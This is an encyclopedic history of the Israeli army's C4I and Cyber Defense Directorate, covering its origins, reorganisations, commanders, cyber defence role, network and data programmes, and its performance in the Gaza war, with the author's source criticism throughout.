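# The IDF C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate: history, structure and leadership

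## From signal service to General Staff directorate, 1937 to 2011

The C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate is the branch of the Israeli General Staff responsible for the communications, computers and data networks of the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), and for defending them against cyber attack. C4I stands for command, control, communications, computers and intelligence. The Hebrew word is *tikshuv*, a blend of the words for communication and computing. It has no settled English translation, so the directorate also appears in English as the Computer Service Directorate, the ICT Directorate and the Teleprocessing Branch. Until May 2017 its official name was the C4I Directorate.

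A major general heads the directorate. According to the IDF's *C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate* (2021), a short official description, it answers to the Chief of Staff, works with the Operations Directorate, and exists mainly to give field commanders the technology they need to manage a battle. It is the Israeli equivalent of J6, the communications and computers branch of an American-style joint staff, while the Military Intelligence Directorate corresponds to J2 and the Operations Directorate to J3. The comparison is loose, because the directorate also writes software and runs its own computing centres. Unit 8200, the well-known signals intelligence unit, intercepts other people's communications and belongs to Military Intelligence, not to the C4I directorate.

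The directorate is also distinct from the C4I Corps, although the press often uses the two names interchangeably. The corps is the professional body of soldiers who train as signallers, network operators and signal officers, under a brigadier general with the title of chief signals officer. Its members work all over the army. A signal officer in an infantry battalion belongs to the corps but takes orders from the battalion commander, while the directorate is responsible for the networks that the officer's equipment connects to. The directorate now has five divisions, each under a brigadier general, including one for artificial intelligence.

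### Signals and computers before 2003

The corps is much older than the directorate. It descends from the communications service set up in 1937 by the Haganah, the main Jewish underground militia in British-ruled Palestine. The first course for Morse radio operators took place that year, and the service ran twelve clandestine stations. In 1938 it brought 150 carrier pigeons into the country. Jewish volunteers from Palestine served in the British Army's Royal Corps of Signals during the Second World War, and the first course for signal officers followed in 1947. During the blockade of Jerusalem a few months later, the armoured vehicles that travelled to the city carried radio sets.

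The new state's army established its Communications Corps on October 14, 1948. Ya'akov Yanai, who had commanded the underground Haganah signal service since November 1945, led the corps until November 1949. The corps still traces its origins to that service. *חיל הקשר והתקשוב ב׳חרבות ברזל׳* (Rosenne, 2026), a history of the corps in the war that began in October 2023, quotes an October 2022 letter in which the chief signals officer at the time made this claim. Daniel Rosenne is a retired colonel, and the book was published by the association that commemorates the corps's fallen. It is well informed and sympathetic to the corps. The corps added electronics to its name under Yishayahu Lavi, who commanded it from 1957 to 1962, and added computers later.

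Military computing began separately from the signal service. Udi Shani, writing as head of the directorate in *השפעת צה״ל על פיתוח טכנולוגיות ההיי-טק*, an undated article on the army's influence on Israeli high technology, states that the IDF was among the first organisations in the world to buy, install and run a second-generation computer, one built from transistors. The central computing unit, Mamram (an abbreviation of "centre of computers and information systems"), runs the shared machines and infrastructure on which other units' software depends. Separate software houses emerged to serve the logistics and manpower directorates.

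Shani claimed that the training soldiers received in these units also brought large economic benefits. He cited research by Colonel Shai Basson, who commanded one of the directorate's software houses. Basson estimated that a yearly intake of about 400 software soldiers cost some 31.6 million shekels over six years of service and added more than 901 million to national output in about ten years after discharge, a return of roughly 29 to 1. This ratio may overstate the value of the training. Shani himself wrote that the technical units choose the country's best recruits almost without competition, and many of those recruits would presumably have done well in industry without the army's training.

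*חיל הקשר, האלקטרוניקה והמחשבים במערכה ברצועת הביטחון בלבנון* (Rosenne, 2021), a study of the corps in the strip of southern Lebanon that Israel held until 2000, describes how computers came into use in the field during the long fight there. In 1988 the IDF received an American artillery-locating radar, and the corps connected it to a command system. For the first time, a map on a screen showed in real time where a rocket or mortar round had come from and where it had landed. Most military software of the period displayed only letters and numbers; the first graphical system entered use that year. At the beginning of 1989 the IDF gave the corps overall responsibility for computing and merged computer operations with signals at every level from the General Staff down to brigades and battalions.

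The army began to operate faster in the 1990s. In a 1993 operation against Hezbollah it tried a method called "collect and attack", which closely linked those who found targets with those who fired on them. It improved the method in a second operation in 1996. In 1995 the General Staff and the regional commands ran an exercise entirely on computerised command systems, without paper maps. A system that joined operations and fire control followed in 1998.

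### The directorate of March 2003

When the IDF created the C4I Directorate on March 3, 2003, it already had plenty of computers, but the air force, navy and ground forces had no dependable way to exchange the data on them. Lieutenant Colonel Lior Levy later wrote in *מוכנות צה"ל לטרנספורמציה הדיגיטלית*, published in the military journal *Maarachot*, that the reform aimed to bring connectivity to the whole IDF.

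The directorate took over functions from the corps and became its superior. On the same day the IDF formed Lotem, a technology organisation that combined units from the corps and from the General Staff's communications division. Lotem develops, installs and maintains the systems that all the services share, and sets their technical standards. Mamram became part of Lotem and continued to run the central computers. Other Lotem units operate the communications network and engineer new links. Another unit, Matzpen, formed by merging two earlier software houses, writes command and management software.

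In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a navy lookout sees five armed men come out of the water near a beach. The navy's system stores the sighting but shows it only on navy screens. The nearest tank belongs to the army and the nearest helicopter to the air force. The lookout's headquarters telephones the army's regional command, where an officer writes down the position, types it into the army's system and has somebody read it over the radio to the tank. Headquarters also calls the air force, where another person types in the same position. Each hand-over takes time and risks an error such as two swapped digits, and headquarters has to make the calls again if the men move.

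On a shared network, the lookout enters the sighting once. The network sends it as a record with a position, a time and an identifying number, in a format that all three services' systems can read. The same mark appears on the screens of the tank crew, the patrol boat and the officer directing the helicopter. When the lookout corrects the position, the mark moves on every screen.

In the summer of 2014, Hamas divers landed near Kibbutz Zikim, just north of Gaza. Eyal Zelinger, then the chief signals officer, said in an interview that Rosenne reproduces that a navy lookout spotted the squad. A drone and attack helicopters were in the air, tanks and infantry were on land, and a missile boat was at sea. Zelinger said they could strike much sooner once all of them saw the same picture. He was judging the work of his own corps, but Saar Tzur, who led an armoured brigade in the same campaign, described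 the benefits as a user. Tzur recalled that describing one window among thousands in Gaza over the radio took five to ten minutes, whereas marking it with a pen on a touchscreen gave every force in the battle the target's number at once. However, his example involves only ground forces, which all used one system, and passing the same target to a ship or an aircraft is harder.

### "To live and fight on the network"

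Shani set out the directorate's guiding idea in a May 2005 *Maarachot* article on an overall concept for C4I in the IDF. Rosenne gives its motto as "to live and fight on the network". Shani explained some of the reasoning in his article on high technology, where he called technology a "force multiplier" that over the long run provides more security at a lower cost, above all in lives. He added that the army also needs technology to manage itself, as a very large company would.

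The first plan went by the name "IDF on the network" and had three programmes:

- *Merhavim* ("spaces") widened connectivity, linking the IDF's sites and forces by broadband.
- *Olamot* ("worlds") was to define a common language and technical protocols, so that the services' separate command-and-control systems could connect.
- *Haganot* ("defences") dealt with the protection of information against cyber threats.

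The lookout's report needs all three. Without a link of sufficient capacity, it never reaches the tank. Without a common protocol, it arrives but the tank's system cannot interpret it, because one service may record a position on a different grid or use the word "target" for something another service calls a suspicion. *Olamot* was probably the hardest of the three, because agreeing on a protocol requires each service to change software that already works for its own purposes, while laying cable takes money and time. Once the services share a network, an intruder who gets into one part of it can corrupt or erase reports that everyone else relies on, so protection belonged in the plan from the start.

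Levy argues that the 2003 change failed to achieve its purpose because the services had urgent operational needs that could not wait for a common solution, and because nobody regulated C4I across the whole IDF. Each service in effect built its own independent system. Until the multi-year plan called Gideon, in the second half of the 2010s, the directorate connected these systems one pair or one problem at a time, with no overall architecture. Levy describes the result as enormous investment for minor output.

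Levy was arguing for a central body with authority over all the services' digital projects, and a record of fragmentation supports that argument. But Levy was also a C4I officer, head of that branch in the headquarters for operations deep in enemy territory, and so was criticising people in the same line of work. The State Comptroller of Israel's *פרויקטים בתחום התקשוב* (2017), an outside audit of C4I projects, also points to fragmentation. It examined a project to let information flow automatically between the systems of several services and other military bodies. When the audit closed in June 2015, twelve years after the founding, the IDF was still bringing that project into service in stages.

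Sources disagree about whether the directorate acts as the IDF's regulator for C4I. *The Bit & Frequency War* (Rojkes Dombe, 2017), which draws heavily on unnamed people in the directorate, states that it regulates all C4I matters. Levy, writing after September 2019, still wanted the IDF to start exercising such authority. Both could be right if the directorate had formal authority but could not make the air force or navy give up a system it had paid for. People in the directorate acknowledged to Rojkes Dombe that pulling a target from the General Staff's target bank was still "a fairly complex procedure".

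### Who controls the signal soldiers

In 2005, the directorate lost the C4I Corps. The IDF was reorganising its Ground Forces Command, the headquarters that builds and trains the land army, and moved four support corps into it: logistics, ordnance, adjutant and C4I. In 2007, the IDF decided to return the C4I Corps to the directorate, and it did so in 2008.

There was a sensible argument for the first move. Most field signallers spend their service with ground units, so the command that trains tank crews and infantry has good reason to train their radio operators alongside them. On this view, signals is an army support trade like fuel or repairs. The argument against the move was that if the ground forces' systems must work with those of the air force and the navy, the directorate that sets the standards needs a say over the people who install and run the equipment at the front. For about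 three years, the directorate was responsible for the concept, the software houses and the central computers but did not control the corps.

The Second Lebanon War, Israel's campaign against Hezbollah in the summer of 2006, fell within those three years. Rojkes Dombe reports as a lesson of that war that the regional commands had not received the support they needed from the directorate. The 2007 decision may have been a response, since the dates fit, but that account does not connect the two. The complaint could equally have supported those who wanted signals closer to the ground commanders.

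The later arrangement was a compromise. By 2017 the chief signals officer ran a division inside the directorate that mainly served the ground forces and the regional commands. If a communications fault stopped an air strike that a regional command needed, the chief signals officer could order Mamram to fix it, but another part of the directorate could overrule the order if the General Staff needed Mamram's people for something more urgent. A battalion's signallers still took their daily orders from the battalion. The IDF's 2008 decision settled only which headquarters the signals profession as a whole belongs to.

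### The first three heads

The first head was Major General Yitzhak Harel. Shani came second, though his place in the order is partly a fairly safe inference. He signed as head of the directorate, and a biographical sheet, *אלוף עמי (עמיקם) שפרן* (2020), lists Ami Shafran as the third head, from November 2006 to October 2011. Harel and Shani must therefore have split the period from March 2003 to November 2006. The date of their handover is less certain. Shani wrote the concept in May 2005, which suggests but does not prove that he had taken over by then.

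The post had come to attract officers like Shafran, who trained as a signal officer and then spent much of his service in research and development. Born in 1954, he joined the Golani infantry brigade in 1972. He headed the research and development department of the Intelligence Corps, represented Israeli defence research in Washington, and ran the research unit of the defence ministry's weapons-development administration. He had also been an aide to the Chief of Staff and head of the defence minister's ministry staff, so he knew the offices that decide budgets. He has degrees in electrical engineering and business administration.

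Shafran took over while the corps was still under the Ground Forces and was in charge when it returned. In 2011 the IDF outsourced a large part of its traditional signal work. Rojkes Dombe reports that Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence company, took over all but the simplest maintenance of the army's VHF radios, put its own laboratories in the regional commands' equipment bases, and committed to keeping more of the radios working. The bases increasingly shifted to running networks. Shafran left the army in 2011 and went into business, and since 2013 he has headed a centre for cyber innovation at Ariel University.

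## Cyber defence and the digital programme, 2011 to 2023

In 2010 Gabi Ashkenazi, then Chief of Staff, divided the IDF's cyber warfare work. Unit 8200 kept attack and intelligence collection, and the C4I Directorate gathered defence into a new division. Yaakov Katz reported in *The Jerusalem Post* in 2011 that a colonel had taken charge of the division a few weeks earlier. The colonel had previously commanded Matzov, the centre for encryption and information security. Matzov writes the codes that protect the networks of the IDF, the Shin Bet (the domestic security service) and the Mossad (the foreign intelligence service), as well as the mainframe computers of the national electricity, water and telephone companies. The directorate also formed a team of specialists who play the enemy and try to break through the IDF's firewalls and encryption.

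The arrangement matched each organisation's existing strengths. A team that breaks into a foreign network to read it has already done much of the work needed to damage it, so it made sense for one unit to do both. Defenders need detailed knowledge of their own machines and the authority to disconnect them. The directorate had that knowledge and authority for the networks it ran, but probably much less of either for those of the air force and the navy.

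Three major generals led the directorate for most of the following decade. Wikipedia's *C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate (Israel)* dates Uzi Moskovitch's term from October 24, 2011 to March 28, 2016, and Nadav Padan's from June 13, 2016 to February 4, 2018, with no explanation for the eleven-week gap between them. Lior Carmeli then served until January 19, 2022, when Eran Niv took over. Wikipedia is weak evidence for exact days, but other records are consistent with these dates. Ami Shafran's biographical sheet says he left in October 2011, and the IDF's description of the directorate still named Carmeli as head on December 29, 2021.

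### Three founding dates for one division

Katz's report dates the founding of the cyber defence division to 2011. In September 2026, Yossi Hatoni reported for the Israeli technology site People and Computers on a conference marking the division's tenth anniversary, which implies that it was founded in 2016. *Focusing on AI and electronic warfare, IDF restructures computer service directorate* (Fabian, 2025) gives 2018. Each date probably refers to a real step in the division's creation.

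A colonel headed the 2011 body, which suggests that it was smaller than what the IDF now calls a division. It got its own brigadier general in mid-2016. Until then Danny Bren, whom Ynetnews describes as the founder of the first cyber defence unit, had held one post covering both defence and Lotem. When Bren retired, the IDF split the post. Rami Malachi took Lotem, and an officer identified only as Brigadier General N. took defence. The mid-2016 date comes from C4ISRNET's *Israel builds cyber headquarters*, which repeated parts of the Ynetnews report on July 1, 2016. The 2018 date most likely refers to a reorganisation of the whole directorate that was due to take full effect by the middle of that year.

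Sources appear to differ on when Matzov joined the defence division. Katz's account suggests that encryption belonged with the new defence body from the start, but Rosenne describes Matzov and the centre for electronic warfare and spectrum as moving into the division during the multi-year plan that began in 2020. The division may have relied on Matzov for years before taking formal command of it.

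In 2016 the IDF's cyber defenders received an underground headquarters, several storeys deep, in the centre of the country. It was to operate around the clock under Colonel H., with intelligence staff sitting beside the cyber soldiers. It was responsible only for the military's own networks. The Shin Bet protected critical civilian infrastructure, and the Defence Ministry protected its own networks and those of the arms companies. When he retired, Bren said that Iran and Hezbollah combined cyber capabilities and physical destruction in a single operational concept. He also doubted whether the IDF could change as fast as the technology.

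### The cyber command that the IDF did not build

On June 15, 2015 the IDF announced that it would establish a cyber command within two years. A team appointed by Gadi Eisenkot, the new Chief of Staff, and led by the head of Military Intelligence had recommended the change. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to set up unified cyber division within 2 years* cited a source who said that every operational order now had to deal with cyber. *הממד החמישי* ("The Fifth Dimension"), an undated article in *Maarachot*, had already called for a cyber command. It argued that networks were a new arena of war after land, sea, air and space, where forces could strike a distant enemy in thousandths of a second without risking soldiers.

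Meir Elran and Gabi Siboni set out the reasoning for the change in *Establishing an IDF Cyber Command*, published in July 2015 by the Institute for National Security Studies at Tel Aviv University. They argued that cyber operations need long planning followed by very fast and exact execution, and that dividing them between two directorates had not helped. In their view, a command directly under the Chief of Staff could compete for money and people. It would also ease the load on Military Intelligence, which had to warn of war as well as attack enemy networks. They did not expect the change to be easy. The command would still depend on Unit 8200 for intelligence, and they suggested that Military Intelligence could act as its contractor, as it already did for the air force and navy.

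A single commander might resolve conflicts between intelligence and defence faster. In a hypothetical case, Unit 8200 is reading a server in Beirut and finds a program written to erase the IDF's supply records. The defenders want it immediately so they can search their own computers for it. But if they block it everywhere on the same day, whoever wrote it may realise that somebody has been reading the server, and Unit 8200 would lose the source. One commander could weigh the supply records against the source and decide within minutes. Under the split, two major generals have to agree or take the question to the Chief of Staff. The same case can also support the split, because a commander whose career depends on successful attacks and good intelligence might protect the source for too long, and a separate defender would have good reason to object.

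In mid-2016 Eisenkot was still considering several options, including putting all cyber work in one organisation. Ynetnews expected the new branch to begin operating in 2017, but it never did. SpaceWatch.Global (2017) reported in May that the IDF had decided against a unified command after senior Military Intelligence officers objected. A senior officer had said in January that the army wanted to avoid mistakes made elsewhere and did not want to harm intelligence gathering that was working well. Military Intelligence also had its own interest in objecting, since it stood to lose its attack units. But an anonymous official on the cyber defence side supported the decision too, telling Gross in *IDF scraps plans for a unified cyber corps* that reorganising the army was like "going into a jungle and trying to garden it". The official added that cyber would still get more money, staff and training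 under the Gideon multi-year plan.

In the same month the C4I Directorate became the C4I and Cyber Defense Directorate. According to SpaceWatch.Global, it had previously been responsible only for running networks, but would now defend all IDF networks and could respond to attacks on them. One officer called this "a change of DNA, not just a change of words". The directorate had had a defence division since 2011, so the duty was not entirely new. The new elements were probably its responsibility for every network in the army, including those that the services had built for themselves, and its permission to respond to attacks.

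### Preparing for attacks on networks and frequencies

The directorate then rebuilt itself around the assumption that an enemy would attack its networks in the next war. Rojkes Dombe described the result in December 2017. People in the directorate reasoned that nearly every combat process now ran on computers and radio, so the electromagnetic spectrum and the computer network needed the same kind of defence as a position on the ground. For example, an enemy who jammed the radio link between a drone and an artillery battery would stop the battery from firing at what the drone saw.

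Three divisions ran and defended the networks:

- The Command, Control, Communications and Network-Centric Warfare Division, under the chief signals officer, served the ground forces and the regional commands.
- The Cybersecurity Division watched over all IDF networks and worked with the Shin Bet and the civilian cyber authority.
- The Digital Dimension Division, which was new and very small, was the operations centre of the head of the directorate.

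Lotem, which built the systems, remained a separate unit. The Digital Dimension Division followed the General Staff's plans for the next 72 hours and decided where scarce communications should go. If a system was overloaded, the division could cut off formations that were not taking part in the advance.

The Digital Dimension Division also had to settle disputes between the signals division and the Cybersecurity Division. When the signals division finds an intruder in a unit's network, it tends to disconnect the unit before the damage spreads. The cyber defenders prefer to leave it connected and trace the attack to its source. Both responses are reasonable, and someone has to choose between them quickly. But the head of the Cybersecurity Division also managed the Digital Dimension Division, so one party to the dispute ran the body that settled it. A permanent representative of the signals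 division sat with the cyber defenders to reduce friction. Rosenne describes a similar arrangement in later years, in which the head of the defence division directed the use of networks for the General Staff and the services through a "dimension" centre.

The new structure also gave the directorate a role in planning attacks, although Unit 8200 still had the offensive cyber work. The directorate joined the General Staff's operational planning and began to propose targets. A Hezbollah communications centre that disrupted Israeli operations, for example, could be added to the target bank for the air force or a regional command to strike.

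Israel Defense's *Towards an IDF Cyber Arm?* reports a conference speech in which Padan gave his own reasons. "You cannot erect a fence around the web," he said, and assume that everything is fine. He argued that a fixed fence and watchtower are easy to get past, so the defence had to move and act before an attack arrived. Padan called this a profound change and said that the directorate was taking its first steps, within careful limits. It was building a command post for the cyber force and had set up an intelligence department. These steps look more like what a defender needs to act before an attack than the beginnings of a cyber arm, a possibility the magazine raised.

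Padan also worried that soldiers could not absorb the technology. He complained that a battalion commander might use only 40 percent of what a command system could do, because developers kept adding features nobody wanted. He asked for simpler systems and named three priorities: the "network IDF", cloud computing and better security throughout the army.

### From "the IDF on the network" to "a network IDF"

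The "network IDF" concept dates from 2014, during Moskovitch's term, and replaced "the IDF on the network", the plan that followed the directorate's founding in 2003. Omer Dagan and Lior Bar-Lev write in *בדרך לעליונות דיגיטלית עוצרים בדלפי* (2020), an article for an IDF journal, that the earlier plan stalled because the services, led by the air force, resisted it in the name of their independence. The directorate then concentrated on the land army and the General Staff, with which it had older ties.

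Dagan and Bar-Lev attribute this partly to turf wars, but also to the planners' failure to show commanders what they would gain in battle from deep integration. Each service therefore compared a vague benefit with a definite loss of control. They borrow a comparison from Eran Ortal, a brigadier general who had written on the subject in 2016, between wiring together a satellite navigation device, a laptop, a mobile phone and a camera, and building a smartphone. "The IDF on the network" took the first approach, connecting the services' existing systems as they were. "A network IDF" was supposed to take the second, with common broadband, common computing centres and shared digital workspaces.

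The summer 2014 war in Gaza was the network's first large test. Rosenne calls it the first campaign in which the IDF fought through the network on land, at sea and in the air, and says the army added some of the systems during the fighting. Tzur, the brigade commander who valued marking targets on a touchscreen, also recalled a night attack in which an intelligence officer used the system to mark ten houses suspected of containing explosives. Tzur fired one shell at each, and seven blew up. The story illustrates how intelligence could reach a tank crew in time to be useful, but Tzur chose it as the moment that convinced him and did not mention attacks where the information was wrong.

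Zelinger, as chief signals officer, went further, saying the vision had been achieved with enormous success. Later accounts are less positive. Asher Wallach, a retired brigadier general who spoke at the same conference as Padan, admitted there was a gap between the vision and reality, and doubted that everything needed to be connected to everything else. Dagan and Bar-Lev wrote in 2020 that the network IDF was advancing slowly.

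Distance was one obstacle, as Rojkes Dombe reported that the army's broadband cellular network reached only a few kilometres beyond Israel's borders. Past that point, vehicles relied on a satellite link with much less capacity, and signallers could lay cable only along a secure route. People in the directorate argued that a tank must be able to fight without help from a distant headquarters, and the directorate's operations staff were working out how units should cope when the connection weakened.

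### Carmeli, Momentum and the Digital Transformation Administration

Carmeli came to the directorate after commanding the division responsible for the West Bank. In his foreword to *Digital 2.0*, an issue of the IDF journal *Bein Haktavim* published before October 2020, he wrote that he had seen there what a "smart space" of sensors and data could do for routine security. He thought the obvious next step was to extend it to war across several services. This is a much bigger step than he acknowledges, because cameras in the West Bank stay in place and have reliable connections, while an armoured brigade in Lebanon moves through terrain where the enemy may be jamming its radios.

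Carmeli saw AI as a way to draw conclusions from very large amounts of data almost instantly, so that commanders could make better decisions. He asked above all that every new weapon fit a common digital architecture, so that it could exchange information with the others, and that the army develop and update its software much faster. He acknowledged that reliance on networks gave enemies a new way to hurt the IDF, but he considered falling behind the greater risk and wanted defence designed into systems from the start. Carmeli also wrote that digital change was a means to defeating the enemy, and he believed that victory now required it.

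Momentum, the multi-year plan for 2020 to 2024 under Chief of Staff Aviv Kochavi, provided the money and authority. It aimed to make combat units more lethal by combining land, air, sea, intelligence and cyber forces in the same operation. The directorate's part of the plan included common computing, control of the spectrum and a move from separate data centres to cloud computing. Rosenne considers that the May 2021 fighting in Gaza demonstrated the new abilities. Papers that the IDF later captured showed that Hamas had considered the campaign a strategic victory for itself, so the outcome is poor evidence for the network's value.

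According to The Times of Israel's *As IDF goes high-tech, new ‘digital transformation’ commander takes role* (2019), the IDF formed the directorate's Digital Transformation Administration in 2018 under Brigadier General Omer Dagan, co-author of the 2020 article, and Ziv Avtalion succeeded him on November 7, 2019. Its task was to connect all branches to one "operational internet". The 2020 article dates its creation to the preceding year, perhaps because the Administration received its full General Staff mandate only then.

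That mandate addressed the directorate's long-standing lack of power over the services. The head of the directorate became the IDF's chief digital officer, and each service appointed a digital officer with authority over its own developers. Projects had previously drawn up their own architecture and then sought approval. Now the Administration was to set the architecture first, and projects had to work within it. Kochavi wanted the rules to resemble a butterfly, with binding standards as the rigid body and the services' freedom to build what they needed as the flexible wings. The arrangement left open whether an air force officer, for example, would enforce the directorate's rules against the air force's wishes.

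Lotem, meanwhile, worked on what Dagan and Bar-Lev call an "IDF Amazon", a shared cloud from which the services would draw computing and data as companies do from a commercial provider. Because connections beyond the border are weak, the design also gave each brigade or division a "cloudlet" and each battalion a "nano-cloudlet", small local computing centres that would keep working if the link to Israel failed. A battalion cut off behind enemy lines could still combine reports from its own soldiers and drones, but it would receive no new information from outside.

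### The data lake and its factories

To turn millions of reports into something officers could use, the Administration built a data lake, a common store for information that the services had previously kept apart. The lake fed "data factories", each of which processed the data for a particular region, service or type of mission. Aviad Dagan (not to be confused with Omer Dagan), who headed the Administration before the war, had begun his service in the air force (Fabian, 2024, *Maj. Gen. Aviad Dagan takes over IDF Computer Service Directorate*). In remarks that Rosenne reproduces, he described the system and called building the lake nothing short of a miracle, because it had meant breaking down the walls between air, sea and land.

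An invented example shows how this was meant to work. A camera, a radar, a patrol and a drone each report a truck near the northern border, and all four reports go into the lake with their times and positions. The factory for that region matches the reports to a single truck and adds that it stopped at a place from which rockets were fired last month. A factory that deals with rocket fire then moves the truck up its list of targets and calculates that a helicopter could reach it sooner than the nearest artillery could be ready. An officer sees the recommendation and decides whether to attack. Dagan said that the linked factories could in this way prioritise both targets and the forces that might strike them.

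Dagan called data a weapon in every sense, and a cheaper one than an F-35 fighter. He described AI as the "X factor" that would give the IDF superiority on the battlefield. He said that people would still make the decisions, which would become smarter, more accurate and faster. However, if the officer sees only the three targets at the top of a list, software has already excluded the rest. If the four reports actually came from two trucks, the officer cannot easily notice the mistake. Human judgement counts for more when the officer has both access to the original reports and time to read them, but the system was designed to save time. Dagan also said that the army still had a long way to go.

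The corps also had to change to get the data to the soldiers who needed them. According to Rosenne, a company commander now went into the field with a soldier carrying a command-and-control terminal as well as the usual radio operator. A battalion's signals section grew to between 12 and 15 soldiers, with two career non-commissioned officers and two officers. Under the programme "To the Edge of the Dimension", the corps merged 22 occupations into nine and placed data analysts and technology officers with brigades and divisions. A shortage of conscripts slowed the work, which was still under way in the summer of 2023. That August the army updated its digital system for ground forces and added the Pillar of Fire application to commanders' secure mobile phones. The application let commanders see their forces' current positions on a map, measure distances and mark the enemy.

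## The directorate at war, October 2023 to late 2025

The directorate had spent years preparing its networks for hacking and jamming, but the damage on October 7, 2023 was physical. Hamas attacked at 6:29 a.m., hit most of the unmanned signal sites along the Gaza front and overran the camp at Re'im, which held the headquarters of the Gaza Division and its two regional brigades. The IDF did not retake the camp until that evening. Rosenne calls concentrating these headquarters in one badly defended camp a grave mistake. His history comes from the corps's own memorial association, so its criticisms probably deserve more weight than its praise.

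Headquarters further back knew little. According to the inquiry summary the IDF published in February 2025, Southern Command could confirm only three incidents at 7:26, almost an hour into the attack. Until 10:00, the General Staff knew of only 61 percent of what was happening. The attackers had crossed the border fence at 114 points.

Colonel Uri Levin, who commanded the 185th Brigade, drove to the area that day with two jeeps and a handful of other officers. He later wrote in *Maarachot* that command and control had effectively ceased to exist, and that he and the others ran their battles using their private mobile phones. At one point he drew a battle sketch on a Google Maps screenshot and sent it by WhatsApp to an operations officer at Southern Command. The officer, who happened to know Levin, had recognised his voice on the radio. He worked out that Levin was near Kfar Aza, telephoned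 him and connected him to a drone operator.

Yossi Karadi, the chief signals officer, gave a very different account in an April 2024 interview that Rosenne reproduces. He said that the corps's system had survived the attack and that when the attackers hit some signal sites, the system routed traffic to those still standing. In his view, the attackers never really brought down the army's capabilities.

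Levin's story is consistent with both accounts. The radio carried his voice to Southern Command, so part of the network was working. But no headquarters knew where he was or which aircraft could help him, and he got his drone through a personal acquaintance. The people who should have matched him with an aircraft were under attack at Re'im, and many field commanders were dead or wounded. Karadi was judging whether messages could get through, while Levin was judging whether anybody was directing the battle. Karadi was also describing the system as a whole, which could keep working even if a unit beside a wrecked site had no signal.

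The rerouting also needed people. A deputy brigade signal officer who was at Re'im recalled that the sites went down one after another. The signallers had to decide which commanders to keep connected, and moved radio networks to other frequencies so that arriving units could talk. Rosenne adds that the private phones depended on the few sites that signallers kept working. That may be partly true, but Karadi said that people arriving in the area called each other over the ordinary cellular network. He also said in July 2024 that "we failed on October 7".

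In Rosenne's account, headquarters had a clear picture again in less than a day. The army's difficulty hearing from the volunteer security squads in the border villages lasted longer, so developers quickly wrote NETS, a system that shows each squad member's location and exchanges text and voice messages with them. Most Israeli communities had it by the end of the fighting.

### Maps, targets and live video

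The ground invasion of Gaza began on October 27. Its main battle-management system was Tzayad, a Hebrew acronym for "digital land army", which shows friendly forces and marked enemy positions on a shared map. Saar Tzur had praised the system after 2014, but the army had never used it in every manoeuvring unit at once. Karadi recalled that Herzi Halevi, the Chief of Staff, called an urgent night meeting shortly before the invasion because he was unsure the system would cope. Halevi said he wanted to start on Tuesday and asked whether it would work, and Karadi told him to go ahead.

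Tzayad worked, by Rosenne's account, but only with constant effort to handle the load and major repairs during the fighting. The IDF also moved all its units to a newer version of the system while the war went on. Rosenne concludes that Tzayad still needs better links with the air force, the navy and intelligence, which the directorate set out to provide in 2003.

Developers wrote two other popular applications in the first weeks of the war. One of them, MapIt, is an interactive map that gathers the information a commander needs and lets users mark targets for everyone else to see. Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*, a repost of an August 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, quotes a security source who called targets "the heaviest layer on the map" and said every house seemed to have one.

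Rosenne describes the second application, Hunter, in one place as showing where the enemy launches rockets and drones, and in another as managing strikes on targets that forces discover in the field. The two descriptions are compatible, since a launch point is an obvious target. The +972 investigation adds that Hunter uses AI to detect patterns of behaviour. Such a pattern is a less certain basis for an attack than a launch point measured by radar, because someone has to infer what the pattern means.

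Z-Tube, which the army launched in 2017 and greatly expanded during the war, streams live video from drones, aircraft, ships and armoured vehicles. An officer can draw a shape on a map, see which cameras cover that area, open several of them at once and rewind the footage. One officer who had served in an operations room in Gaza told +972 that "you're fighting from inside your laptop" and that when a target appeared, he used the computer to tell a tank crew to fire.

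Matzpen, the directorate's command-software unit, also built Lohem ("warrior"), which matches targets with available forces and lets planners plot strikes that do not interfere with each other. Rosenne reports that the IDF used Lohem to plan most of its strikes on Iran in June 2025.

Getting a signal to soldiers among tall buildings was harder than writing software. Signallers climbed onto roofs under fire to install antennas and relays, creating what Karadi called "bubbles" of communication that moved with the troops. By the end of 2023 the army had put up high masts inside Gaza. Units crowded together interfered with each other's radios, and infantry without vehicles struggled to keep batteries charged. The short distances in Gaza made communication somewhat easier, and Rosenne warns that the corps must prepare to support forces operating much further away.

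The most serious known breach involved Olar, a civilian smartphone that the army had adapted to replace paper maps with digital ones and send its user's position. Hamas obtained some of these devices and, the IDF found, broke into them. The army therefore did not connect Olar to Tzayad. This presumably limited what an intruder could reach, but it also kept soldiers with only an Olar off the main shared picture.

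Central computing brought risks. In May 2025, a few hours before a strike on Yemen, a Mamram team discovered that faulty data from some aircraft systems could make the video less accurate. The team checked one data route after another and fixed the problem 45 minutes before the strike. In June, in the first hours of the campaign against Iran, a storage fault affected several military systems at once, and the team worked for two days to correct it. Both accounts come from a Mamram officer praising the team's work, but they also show how many units now depended on the same machines.

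### The move to commercial cloud services

Mamram ran out of computing power soon after the war began. Its commander, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, described the shortage at a conference near Tel Aviv on July 10, 2024, and +972 and Local Call obtained a recording. Mamram already ran an "operational cloud", which Dembinsky called a weapons platform, on the army's own servers. It held the video portal, target-marking applications and fire-control systems. The ground invasion added so many users that the cloud became overloaded. Mamram switched on every spare server in the army's warehouses and set up another data centre, but it still lacked capacity and, Dembinsky said, had to "go outside, to the civilian world".

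Commercial providers could supply storage and processing within minutes. Dembinsky considered their AI services an even greater advantage and credited the companies with "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides showed the logos of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, but she did not specify what the army had bought from each. Karadi said that month that the war had demanded new capabilities immediately, so the corps was using more civilian products with minimal changes and developing less itself.

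The +972 investigation went further than Dembinsky had, citing three security sources who said that Military Intelligence kept one of its data systems, built on mass surveillance of Gaza's population, on Amazon's servers. The sources considered the operational use of this material negligible compared with that of the data the army stored internally. But three people who took part in attacks said that it had sometimes provided extra information before airstrikes, some of which killed many civilians. In one case, an intelligence officer used it to find out who was in a building where a senior Hamas member was hiding among hundreds of refugees and sick people, and the army called off the strike.

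The army replied that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to the public ones. That may well be true without contradicting the investigation, because intelligence sent directly to Amazon's storage would never have been on the internal cloud. The surveillance store belonged to Military Intelligence. The directorate's only known involvement is Mamram's use of commercial services, which the unit's commander said helped the army fight.

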